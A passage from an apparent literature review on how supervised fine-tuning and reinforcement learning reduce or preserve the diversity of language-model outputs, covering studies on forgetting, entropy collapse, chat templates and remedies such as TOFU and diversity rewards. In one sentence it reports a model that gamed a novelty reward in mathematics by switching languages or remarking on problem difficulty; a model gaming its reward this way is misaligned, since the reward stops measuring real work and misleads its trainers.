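mT5 had never learned to act as an assistant, so its habits may have been easy to overwrite. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, found a milder version of the same effect in three small instruction-tuned models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. They trained each model on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs about energy and engineering, and a separate copy on 9,600 pairs from recent biomedical articles. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' own answers to general instructions averaged about 340.

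| Test | Average change in score (percentage points) | Median words before | Median words after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | −0.4 | none | none |

The researchers scored MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from the probabilities of the answer options, so the models didn't have to write anything. The stable score suggests that the models kept most of their knowledge, but the way they responded changed. One prompt was to write a letter, entirely in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. SmolLM3 originally wrote 155 words. After biomedical training, it wrote one eight-word sentence that began with a capital letter.

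These responses were simplistic, not just concise. The share of IFEval instructions the models followed fell by 11 percentage points for instructions about length, but by at least 55 for those about structure or specific content. On BIG-Bench Hard, the scoring program couldn't extract an answer from 45% of responses, up from 6%. But Shi and colleagues measured length and accuracy, not diversity, so their results don't settle whether repeated responses to the same prompt became more alike.

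The training data were narrow in both subject and style. Self-Rewrite, one of the comparison methods, helps separate the effects of the two because it keeps the facts but has the original model reword the answers before training. It reduced the average loss over the five tests from 28.1 points to 11.5, while the gain on questions about the new facts fell only from 15.2 points to 12.7. Much of the damage therefore seems to have come from the style of the answers.

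InstructReplay did even better. The original model first answers 9,600 general instructions, and a KL penalty then keeps the fine-tuned model's token probabilities close to the original's on those answers. Scores fell by 2.4 points on average, and the models learned the new facts about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. The choice of text for the penalty made a large difference. Applying it to the domain answers left the IFEval score 43 points below its starting value, compared with 14 points for text that the original model had generated without any instruction and about 3 for its answers to instructions. This fits the earlier point that a KL penalty on the training prompts does not directly protect the model's behavior on other prompts.

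### A case where labels did not take over

A model fine-tuned on labels can still give other kinds of answers. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, used LoRA to fine-tune the base model Llama 3.2 3B on one dataset at a time, with 10,000 examples from each, and measured accuracy on ten test sets. One was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which a model that always answered "positive" would score zero. Training on positive and negative film reviews raised the GSM8K score from 9.8% to 12.8%, and training on ratings of products from Flipkart, an online shop, raised it to 14.6%.

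After training on labels, models mostly kept the original length of their responses to tasks that call for longer text, unless the labelled data had a strong length bias. Training on mathematics or code, where the examples are longer, often moved response lengths part of the way towards those of the training data. This shift could improve or worsen performance. Training on code examples, which were about as long as GSM8K solutions, raised the GSM8K score by 9.4 points, while training on Goat, a set of arithmetic problems with much shorter answers, raised it by 3.6.

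The contrast with mT5 could be due to the model, the prompts, the use of LoRA or something else. Shi and colleagues' results give some support to LoRA as an explanation. With LoRA, their models lost 13.7 points on the general tests instead of 28.1, but they also gained only a third as much on the new facts. LoRA may have reduced the carry-over only because the models learned less.

Krishna and colleagues also found that the balance of labels in the training data can affect performance on another task. About 20% of the original Flipkart reviews were negative. When they raised this share to 50% and trained a new model, it strongly favoured "negative" on film reviews, and its accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 77.2% for the model trained on the original mix. They suggest that the new model had learned to associate length with a bad rating, because the negative Flipkart reviews were longer. Such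 a bias mainly changes which answers the model gives, and it can lower or raise the entropy of the labels, depending on which label the model preferred before. The study did not measure diversity.

### The chat template as a trigger

Instruction-tuned models learn from conversations in a fixed layout, the chat template, which uses special markers to show where each turn starts. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether using this template in a prompt makes responses less varied. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with the full template and as plain text. For six tasks, including story completion and questions that need an explanation, they sampled ten responses to each of 512 prompts and measured the embedding distance between responses. For three open-ended requests, such as one for a random news item, they sampled 1,024 responses and calculated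 the entropy of the topics or titles.

Bare prompts gave more variety in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On one set of short stories, the average distance between Llama-3-8B's continuations doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. The entropy of its travel recommendations rose from 1.3 to 2.5. (The published formula would keep this entropy between 0 and 1, so the figures are probably ordinary entropies.)

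The weights were the same within each comparison, so fine-tuning had not erased all of the variety, but a prompt that looked like the training data did not bring out what remained. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones increased diversity only a little, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" kept it below that of a bare request. Token entropy was also lower with the template, especially early in a response.

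Some of the extra variety may have come from worse responses. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the Tülu 3 instruction data, which cover a wide range of tasks. Removing the template from its prompts lowered the model's GSM8K score from 39% to 24%. The model's best responses to general questions also received lower scores from a reward model.

A second version, trained and prompted without any template, avoids this mismatch. It scored 44% on GSM8K, and its responses were more varied than the templated version's on most tasks. The embedding distance was 0.53 without the template and 0.42 with it for stories from writing prompts, and 0.72 and 0.50 for factual questions. The difference was smaller for a set of very short stories (0.40 and 0.36), and for book recommendations the templated version was more varied. The template therefore explains part of the loss of variety on some tasks.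 The experiment shows that a template learned in training can control how varied the responses are, but it does not test whether a narrow dataset has the same effect, because the training data were broad.

### Learning the variety of human answers

Skobelev and colleagues tested whether SFT inherently reduces variety, even when the training data contains a wide range of responses to the same question. They used LoRA to fine-tune two Gemma and two Qwen models, all instruction-tuned and with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The training data came from three large surveys, the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked one survey question. For each group and question, they calculated the collision ratio R against the respondents' answers.

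Three of the four models started with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, where 1 is the human level. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. The improvement also held when the researchers compared the models with respondents whose answers they had left out of training.

A small dataset could have the opposite effect. Qwen3.5-2B was the closest to human variety before training, but early in fine-tuning its ratio rose on all three surveys. On the General Social Survey it reached 2.22, meaning the model had lost more than half of its effective number of answers. The ratio fell again as the dataset grew. The cause was a shortage of data, but someone who fine-tuned this model on a few hundred answers might reasonably conclude that SFT itself causes collapse.

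The second experiment used CodeNet, a collection of programs that people had written to solve set problems. The researchers trained the same four models on accepted Python solutions, had each write 32 programs per problem, and compared the programs' syntax trees. Before training, both Gemma models were less varied than the human programmers and both Qwen models were more varied. The models' median scores, where 1 means as varied as the human programs, started between 0.74 and 1.64, and all four moved towards 1. The comparison covered only programs that a Python parser could read, and a median near 1 can coexist with large errors on individual problems. Still, movement towards 1 from both sides is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning inherently collapses variety.

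These experiments confirm that SFT can teach a model the right amount of variety on the trained task, as the theory predicts. The researchers did not test the survey-trained models on other tasks, such as writing stories or naming boats.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested other tasks, but only with one small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Jo first trained the model to match the spread of Americans' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions. On questions outside the training set, the average distance between the model's distribution and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. After this training, the model's entropy over the answer options rose on most topics in MMLU, whose questions have one correct answer, and it got fewer answers right.

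That is the opposite of cross-task narrowing, but it was not an improvement. The model had plausibly learned to spread its probability over lettered options, and did the same on MMLU because the layout was similar. Carry-over can thus raise entropy if the training targets are spread out. Jo also trained a version on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud*, which are varied but very short. That model lost its creative abilities, so variety in the training answers did not protect the quality of longer responses.

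### Broad instruction data and preference training

Most instruction datasets contain one response to each prompt, so they give a model much less information about variety than a survey does. Klypa and Cherednichenko measured the effect of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset that covers many kinds of instruction but whose responses were all generated by one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Their main measure was Self-BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when responses to the same prompt share more words and phrases. The table covers three models that had only been pretrained. TOFU is the remedy they propose.

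| Model | Stories: base | Stories: SFT | Stories: TOFU | Short prompts: base | Short prompts: SFT | Short prompts: TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 44.5 | 21.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 45.0 | 21.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 | 16.1 |

Ordinary SFT roughly doubled the overlap between stories and more than tripled the overlap between responses to short prompts. The responses also improved. On a scale of 0 to 5, a language model rated Mistral's stories 3.9 on average before SFT and 4.8 afterwards, so some of the lost variety was probably incoherence. The tests used new prompts, but the Alpaca training data also contains requests for creative writing, so the loss is not clear evidence that narrowing spreads across tasks. It does confirm, in larger models, what *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning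 of Large Language Models* had found mainly in smaller ones.

SFT is also only the first stage for most chat models. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared it with the RLHF stage that follows. In summarisation, RLHF further reduced diversity in both wording and meaning, among summaries of the same text and among summaries of different texts. The reduction across different texts matters more here because it means that summaries of unrelated texts became more alike, as would happen if the model used one style for everything. But summarisation was the trained task, and the study found no meaningful differences in diversity in instruction following.

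### Two remedies that pull in different directions

TOFU targets both causes that Klypa and Cherednichenko give for the loss of diversity, neglect of rare patterns and forgetting. It combines GEM, the loss that leaves a model's probabilities flatter than those in the data, with a focal weight that reduces the influence of tokens the model already predicts well. In the three models above, it reversed nearly all of the increase in overlap for stories and about three-quarters of it for short prompts. Story quality was slightly lower than with ordinary SFT (4.6 versus 4.8 for Mistral).

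GEM and the focal weight each restored part of the diversity when used alone, which Klypa and Cherednichenko take as support for both causes. However, raising diversity isn't enough to confirm a cause, because any method that makes a model less confident will tend to increase diversity, whatever reduced it. Another loss they tested, λ-PR, lowered Mistral's overlap on stories to 3.7, far below the base model's, but the quality score dropped to 2.5.

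Their mathematics results give better evidence that the extra variety was useful. They trained three mathematics models on 100,000 worked problems and tested them on similar ones, so this too was the target task. Qwen-2.5-Math-7B solved 38.6% of the MinervaMath problems in at least one attempt with TOFU, against 30.9% with ordinary SFT, while its average success rate hardly changed. On GSM8K, the share solved in at least one attempt rose from 81.7% to 88.0%, but the average success rate fell from 60.1% to 46.8%, which would make TOFU the worse choice there for a user who wants one answer.

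*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines a different problem, the fall in general test scores after narrow SFT. The researchers attribute it to "confident conflicts", tokens to which the model gives a low probability when its entropy is also low. For example, the model may be nearly certain that the next word is "ball" when the training text has "truncated icosahedron". Training on such a token produces a large gradient, which may overwrite unrelated knowledge. When the researchers left out tokens that were among the lowest 15% in both probability and entropy, most of the forgetting disappeared.

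Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT) is a gentler version of this. It multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the model's 20 most likely tokens, scaled so that its maximum is 1. Diao and colleagues tested it after narrow training in mathematics, medicine and the use of software tools, with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Ordinary SFT lowered average accuracy on three general tests by 3.2 to 6.3 points, while EAFT lowered it by 1.0 to 3.9. The two methods performed similarly on the target tasks. The study did not measure the diversity of the responses.

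The two methods can treat the same token in opposite ways. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.97 and two others 0.02 and 0.01, and the training text contains the last. With its strength parameter set to 2, TOFU's focal weight for that token would be about 1.07, compared with 0.03 for a token the model predicts with a probability of 0.9. EAFT's weight would be about 0.05, because almost all of the model's probability is on one token. EAFT gives more weight to points where the model is uncertain, which are often where different responses branch off. It could therefore preserve test scores while still reducing variety, and an experiment would have to measure both to find out.

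In Diao and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics solutions written by a much larger Qwen model lowered IFEval scores by only 1.5 to 4.6 points, whereas training on short factual answers in the InstructReplay experiments lowered them by 33 to 62. The studies used different training settings and mostly different models, but both used data from a single domain, so a narrow subject alone is unlikely to explain the larger drop.

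### Repeated training on a model's own outputs

"Model collapse" refers to the loss of variety that occurs when each model in a series trains on text from the one before. People often cite it as evidence that fine-tuning destroys variety, but fine-tuning a model once is a different procedure. A single round can lose some rare responses by chance. Over several rounds, the losses add up because a response that one model no longer gives is missing from the next model's data.

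In the earlier example with four possible answers, learning the exact frequencies in ten sampled answers raises the average collision probability from 0.30 to 0.37. The average stays at 0.37 if each later model learns from ten new human answers, but it reaches 0.63 after six rounds if each learns from ten of its predecessor's answers. No later round raises the average by more than the first did.

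*No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises the main experiments of 2024. Shumailov and colleagues found that repeated training gradually removed the rare parts of a model's distribution. Guo and colleagues followed language models over several rounds and found that variety of sentence structure fell fastest and creative tasks suffered most. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error stays bounded if developers keep the original data and add each round's text to it, which suggests that much of the danger comes from replacing human text.

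Mitchell ran six rounds of training with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using no human text. In each round, the current model wrote 80 long documents on a fixed set of topics, and the next model trained on 40 of them. The main measure was an entropy rate estimated from how soon phrases recur within a document. After six rounds, the entropy rate was 0.79 bits per word when Mitchell chose the training documents at random and 1.43 when he chose those with the highest entropy rate. The models trained on the highest-entropy documents also used 42% more distinct three-word sequences. This experiment does not test for cross-task narrowing either, because the test topics were the training topics and the measure captures repetition within a document rather than similarity between responses.

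The first round of fine-tuning alone, on 40 documents, reduced average token entropy to a low level, and it stayed there however Mitchell chose the documents. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, dropped from 72.9% to about 67% in the first round and to about 65% by the sixth. Choosing more varied documents did not change this decline. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K did not fall significantly in any run, even as the documents became much more repetitive.

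## Experiments with reinforcement learning on one domain

In SFT, a model can learn to give short or uniform responses from its training examples. RLVR trains the model on its own attempts instead, so any narrowing depends on which attempts the reward reinforces.

Jin and colleagues give the fullest account of how such training affects a model outside the training domain. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already specialised in mathematics, only on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO with 16 attempts at each problem and no KL penalty. They then sampled 64 responses to every question in five mathematics tests and two from other domains, LiveCodeBench for programming and IFEval for following explicit instructions.

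| Test | Average score before (%) | Average score after (%) | pass@64 before (%) | pass@64 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five mathematics tests | 20.4 | 44.1 | 68.4 | 74.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.6 | 7.9 | 30.2 | 33.5 |
| IFEval | 22.7 | 30.2 | 80.5 | 72.9 |

Training on mathematics improved programming by both measures. On IFEval, the average response got better, but the share of prompts with no successful response in 64 attempts rose from about 20% to 27%. Cross-task narrowing could produce this pattern, because a model that varies its responses less has fewer chances of a lucky success on prompts it usually fails. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which followed instructions much better before the training. Its average rose from 74.4% to 77.9%, and its share of prompts with no success in 64 attempts rose from 3.8% to 6.1%.

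Lower entropy doesn't seem to explain the fall, though. Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen model in 19 different ways, which left its token entropy on mathematics between 0.015 and 0.88. IFEval pass@64 fell in every run. It was 71.6% in the run with the lowest entropy and 62.1% in the run with the highest, the reverse of what we would expect if a loss of variety had caused the failures. The study reports no diversity scores for the IFEval responses, so the model may just have become worse at following some kinds of instruction.

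### Entropy on the prompts themselves

Jin and colleagues also measured how certain the model was about the text of the test questions. They averaged the token entropy over each question and divided it by its value before training. This ratio fell and then levelled off on both IFEval and AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, but it fell further on AIME 2024. Llama showed the same difference between trained and untrained domains.

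Mathematics training therefore made the models more certain about text from another domain, but this is only indirect evidence about their responses, because the user writes the prompt. Training could make a model more certain that "boat" follows "Suggest a name for a sailing" without changing how it divides its probability between Kittiwake, Serenity and other names when it responds. However, prompt entropy is measured on the same text before and after training, so changes in the length or accuracy of responses can't distort the comparison.

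The evidence is more direct for responses to mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, the variety of n-grams in the model's solutions closely followed its token entropy during training, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Jin and colleagues do not report this correlation for IFEval or LiveCodeBench.

### Fewer and more similar problems

Jin and colleagues built their more uniform training sets by sorting the problems into 1,000 clusters and keeping only the largest ones. The 616 problems in the smallest set came from nine clusters. The table also includes random sets of the same sizes.

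| Training problems | Final token entropy | Mathematics, average (%) | Mathematics, pass@64 (%) | IFEval, pass@64 (%) | LiveCodeBench, pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 17,000 | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 72.9 | 33.5 |
| 2,538, random | 0.104 | 43.2 | 75.3 | 72.9 | 31.6 |
| 2,538, clustered | 0.087 | 43.3 | 75.1 | 73.1 | 35.7 |
| 616, random | 0.029 | 41.2 | 71.8 | 70.3 | 36.0 |
| 616, clustered | 0.024 | 45.1 | 69.6 | 67.8 | 34.9 |

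Training on 616 random problems lowered the entropy almost as much as training on 616 clustered ones, so most of the drop from 0.118 to 0.024 came from having fewer problems rather than more uniform ones. The model trained on the clustered problems had the highest average score in mathematics but the lowest pass@64, so it had become more reliable on some problems and less able to solve others with repeated attempts.

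The last two columns come close to a test of whether narrower data do more harm to performance on other tasks. On IFEval, pass@64 was lowest after training on the small clustered set, but with 2,538 problems, clustering made no difference. On LiveCodeBench, training on either small set gave slightly better results than training on the full set. If narrower data harm performance on other tasks in this experiment, the effect is limited to one test and the smallest datasets.

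### Keeping entropy up

Lower entropy came with overconfidence. Before training, the Qwen model gave its correct solutions a higher probability per token than its incorrect ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap, so they became a poorer guide to which solutions were right. Adding a small entropy penalty to the objective worsened this problem, and adding a small entropy bonus reduced it.

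One run suggests that a model can improve at mathematics without a large loss of entropy. Before training, Jin and colleagues measured the model's token entropy on the training problems at 0.37. They then added an entropy bonus that applied whenever entropy fell below that level. The trained model had an entropy of 0.31 and an average mathematics score of 45.4%, compared with 0.018 and 45.0% for ordinary GRPO with the same settings.

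The extra entropy didn't improve results on other tasks either. IFEval pass@64 was 69.8%, almost the same as the 70.4% with ordinary GRPO, and the average score on LiveCodeBench was 6.3%, about half the 12.4% with ordinary GRPO. Runs with higher entropy on mathematics tended to have lower average scores in programming (rank correlation −0.89). The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 1.0, at which a high-entropy model is likely to make more random errors, so a lower temperature might have reduced the gap in programming scores.

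### Problems that only the original model solves

Sixty-four attempts at a problem can miss solutions a model gives very rarely. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled models thousands of times per problem before and after RLVR. They treated all responses with the same correct answer as one solution, so in effect they counted the problems each model solved at least once.

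One small model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 problems that its starting model had not, but failed on 175 that its starting model had solved. Both solved another 2,388. All eight models tested lost more problems than they gained, although those with 7 to 14 billion parameters still solved at least 97% of the problems their starting models had solved. Chance accounts for some of the losses, since a model that solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all 8,192 attempts. But chance should produce gains as often as losses, so it can't easily explain why losses were more common in every model.

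Some of the gains had little to do with new reasoning. In a few puzzle tasks, the starting model already had some ability to solve the problems but did not write its answers in the format the checking program required. RLVR trained it to use that format.

These models had different training data, so it is hard to say what caused the losses. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics dataset, one with SFT and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and sampled 256 solutions to each problem in six mathematics tests. The SFT copy gained 101 problems and lost 50, while the DAPO copy gained 48 and lost 112. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training objective causes the shrinkage, which occurred here on the trained domain. A simpler possibility is that SFT uses solutions written by someone else, which can introduce methods the model rarely tries, whereas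 DAPO can only reinforce what the model already produces.

The length of training also mattered. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps. Its pass@256 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, fell from 88.0% to 85.5% over the first 150 steps and to 79.7% by the end. Two studies of the same method could therefore get different results on diversity only because one used longer training.

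### More uncertain tokens, fewer answers

Wu and colleagues also compared token entropy with answer entropy, using 32 solutions to each problem in five mathematics tests.

| Model after RLVR | Token entropy, before and after | Answer entropy, before and after | Average accuracy (%), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44, 0.52 | 1.30, 0.66 | 54.5, 65.4 |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18, 0.29 | 1.61, 0.61 | 43.0, 61.3 |
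| AceReason-7B | 0.37, 0.23 | 0.75, 0.50 | 69.2, 75.2 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.37, 0.16 | 0.75, 0.54 | 69.2, 74.7 |
| AceReason-14B | 0.33, 0.14 | 0.54, 0.38 | 75.4, 79.6 |

Answer entropy fell in all five models, but token entropy rose in two of them. A model can vary more in its choice of each token and still reach the same answer more often. Average token entropy also doesn't account for solution length, which fell from about 10,400 tokens to 6,500 in ProRL and rose from about 1,400 to 5,000 in DAPO-32B. Multiplying average length by average token entropy gives a rough estimate of whole-response entropy. This estimate fell by about a quarter in ProRL and rose more than fivefold in DAPO-32B.

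Answer entropy includes wrong answers and ignores differences in method, so its fall is less worrying than it may seem. Accuracy rose in all five models, which would have tended to lower answer entropy even if the models had kept every correct method.

### The opening of a solution

A researcher can more easily show that a model has lost correct methods if they have a complete list of them. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) therefore used Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program listed every solution to each problem, counting reorderings as the same solution. Zhou and Li then measured coverage, the share of these solutions that appeared in 320 attempts. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on Countdown with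 PPO.

| Stage of training | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| Step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| Step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |

Coverage rose early in training, then fell by 67% between steps 50 and 275. The final model still covered a slightly wider range of solutions than the base model, whose coverage was low mainly because fewer than 3% of its responses were in a valid format. In a second run, which used GRPO on an instruction-tuned model, coverage fell from 46.7% at step 25 to 26.8% at step 450.

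However, coverage still fell from 56% to 29% on 58 problems that the first model solved at both step 50 and step 275, so the later narrowing was not just a result of the model failing on hard problems.

To find where the alternatives disappeared, Zhou and Li looked at the probabilities the model assigned to the listed solutions. Between training steps 25 and 275, the average log-probability per token fell by 4.5 nats for tokens up to the first arithmetic operation, but by only 0.28 nats for later tokens. A typical early token became about 90 times less likely, while a typical later token became about a quarter less likely.

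Zhou and Li then supplied the opening themselves, such as "Let me try: 4 ×", and had the model continue from there. With these openings, the model at step 275 completed a solution of the chosen type 21% of the time, against 1.8% without them. By then, the model had stopped starting some solutions that it could still complete. It had used 28 of the openings at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these 28, the later model completed 53% of the solutions, compared with 48% for the earlier one.

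Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature recovered little of this loss. Asking the model for a different method raised coverage by 1.4 percentage points, and raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 added 1.6. Blending the weights of layers 20 to 28 with those from step 50 raised coverage more, from 11.1% to 15.2%, without lowering accuracy.

Longer mathematics problems showed a similar pattern. One GSM8K problem asks how many cookies a man baked last year, given this year's total and a few adjustments. Qwen2.5-7B worked backwards from the total in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. After RLVR, none of its 64 solutions did so, and 53 set up the same equation. When Zhou and Li gave the trained model first calculations that the base model had used but the trained model no longer did, it reached the right answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH-500.

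SFT on Countdown solutions led to much higher coverage than GRPO. The model's coverage was 47% with one example solution per problem and 77% with eight. One SFT model had a pass@1 of 33% and covered 71% of the solutions, while the GRPO model had a pass@1 of 43% and covered 27%. Training on a narrow subject therefore doesn't necessarily limit a model to a few solutions. But all the Countdown models were trained and tested on one game, so the result doesn't show how varied their outputs would be on other tasks, such as naming a boat.

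### From puzzles to mathematics

Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning on one domain affects others. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) cite reports that training on mathematics brought broad gains, and studies in which training on one domain mainly sharpened behaviour in that domain. They cite a 2025 study by Huan and colleagues, on mathematics training and general abilities, as an example of the narrower effect.

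In their own experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on four kinds of logic puzzle, first with SFT on solutions by a DeepSeek model and then with reinforcement learning. They tested it on 100 difficult mathematics problems. A classifier labelled each passage of a solution by its role, such as calculating, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking from a failed approach.

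| Stage | pass@1 (%) | pass@32 (%) | Hypotheses per solution | Backtracks per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5 | 16 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| After SFT | 2.7 | 23 | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 29 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| After reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 3.2 | 36 | about 1.2 | about 0.4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles made the model propose 70% fewer hypotheses and backtrack 80% less in mathematics. On the puzzles themselves, both fell by more than 95%. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that the model had become good at choosing the right approach to a puzzle, so trying others rarely earned a reward. Keeping to one approach is less useful in hard mathematics, where the first approach often fails.

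This is clear evidence that reinforcement learning on one domain can remove a kind of behaviour in another. The model solved more problems than before, however, so it isn't evidence of a general collapse. Its solutions didn't become simplistic either. The longest unbroken run of setting up, calculating and checking grew from an average of 3.2 steps to 6.6, and hypotheses were more common than in the model before any puzzle training. The study did not measure how much the model's solutions to the same problem differed from one another.

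The novelty bonus gave extra reward to correct puzzle solutions that contained tokens the SFT model considered unlikely. It restored much of the lost behaviour and raised pass@32 from 29% to 36%. It is doubtful that the restored behaviour caused the improvement. The model produced 24 correct solutions to the 16 problems that were solvable only with the bonus, and only three of those solutions contained the hypothesis and backtracking patterns the researchers were looking for. The improvement also amounts to only seven of the 100 test problems.

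### What the remedies suggest about the causes

In Jin and colleagues' runs, entropy collapsed mainly because training rewarded successful solutions. When they trained only on solutions with average or above-average rewards, entropy ended at 0.015. When they trained only on those with average or below-average rewards, it ended at 0.88. Rewarding a solution mostly strengthens tokens that were already likely, whereas penalising a sampled token returns some probability to its alternatives.

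The limits on how much each update can change a token's probability also affected entropy. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 left the model with an entropy of 0.54, compared with 0.018 under the usual limits. Relaxing the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.72 instead left it slightly below the usual result, at 0.016. Removing both limits gave 0.067, so the usual limits worsened the collapse.

Jin and colleagues found that the simple covariance law predicted entropy changes poorly during training. They suggest this is because the law assumes plain gradient descent, while real training uses an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. Yu and colleagues instead used the actual changes in token scores between checkpoints, and the covariance then predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases. Entropy falls when training raises the scores of likely tokens, but a token's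 advantage is not enough to predict how much its score will rise.

*The Choice of Divergence* attributes the loss of diversity to the direction of the KL divergence, but Jin and colleagues saw entropy collapse without any KL penalty. A reverse KL penalty is therefore not necessary for collapse, although a different penalty could still help prevent it.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers another explanation: most updates go to problems the model already solves. These updates make its responses more uniform without helping it solve new problems. Giving already-solved problems less weight raised the average pass@k on several tests, as this explanation predicts, but noticeably lowered pass@1.

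Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen models with six algorithms, several of which aim to control entropy, and measured how much of the original variety of correct strategies remained. The models lost some variety under every algorithm, retaining between 84% and almost 100%. The algorithm that retained the least had driven token entropy close to zero early in training, yet the smaller model kept 84% of its strategic variety and the larger one kept 86%. Models could therefore still use more than one method even when their tokens had become nearly deterministic during training. The study used one random seed, and one run with an algorithm designed to limit entropy loss broke down, with accuracy on MATH-500 falling from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps.

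A more direct remedy is to reward variety itself. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each response's quality score by a diversity score. The diversity score was higher the more a response differed in meaning from the others to the same prompt, as judged by a classifier that compared them in pairs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real chat requests. The average number of distinct responses to open-ended prompts was 5.28 before training, 2.08 after ordinary GRPO and 5.49 with the diversity reward. Judged quality was also higher with the diversity reward than with ordinary GRPO.

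Under ordinary GRPO, the number of distinct responses fell by three-fifths, but the share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%, so measuring those sequences alone would have missed most of the loss of diversity. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences in mathematics, the model earned the bonus by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

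Part of the improvement on chat requests came from a change in how GRPO scales rewards. GRPO normally divides the differences between rewards by their standard deviation, which magnifies small and possibly meaningless differences when a reward model gives all the responses similar scores. Removing this division alone raised the number of distinct responses from 2.08 to 2.28, and adding the diversity reward alone raised it to 3.35. The full recovery to 5.49 required both changes.

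The diversity reward also helped in mathematics, where Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 10,000 problems. Averaged over four competition tests, the model solved 26.9% of problems in a single attempt (pass@1), compared with 23.4% under ordinary GRPO, and 61.0% within 128 attempts (pass@128), compared with 53.4%.

Real chat requests cover many topics, so the chat experiment shows that training on broad subject matter can also cause a large loss of diversity. But GX-Chen and colleagues found almost no loss in a similar experiment with chat requests and a learned reward, so broad training doesn't always have this effect.

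## Comparisons of released models

Most of these experiments studied a single stage of training. The models people use have gone through several, and outsiders rarely know what data each stage used. Olmo 3 is an exception because its data and checkpoints are public.

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tests covering summarisation, programming, mathematics, factual questions, instruction following, story writing and contested values. They used 164 to 817 prompts per test and sampled 16 responses to each prompt.

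The 13 versions are a base model and 12 models trained from it. Three are Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and three are Instruct models, which answer directly. Each of these two lines has one checkpoint after SFT, one after DPO and one after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The remaining six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers removed the written reasoning before scoring, so the results cover only the final answers.

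The table shows how much of the base model's diversity of meaning remained after each stage, measured by embedding distance and averaged over the 15 tests.

| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six) | no such stage | no such stage | 93% |

### Broad subjects, few sources

The Think line, the branch described earlier with two teachers (QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1), lost diversity on every test during SFT. The drops ranged from 45% on IFEval to 80% on XSum, a set of news summaries. The SFT data covered many subjects, including mathematics, programming and real conversations with chatbots, but came from a narrow set of sources.

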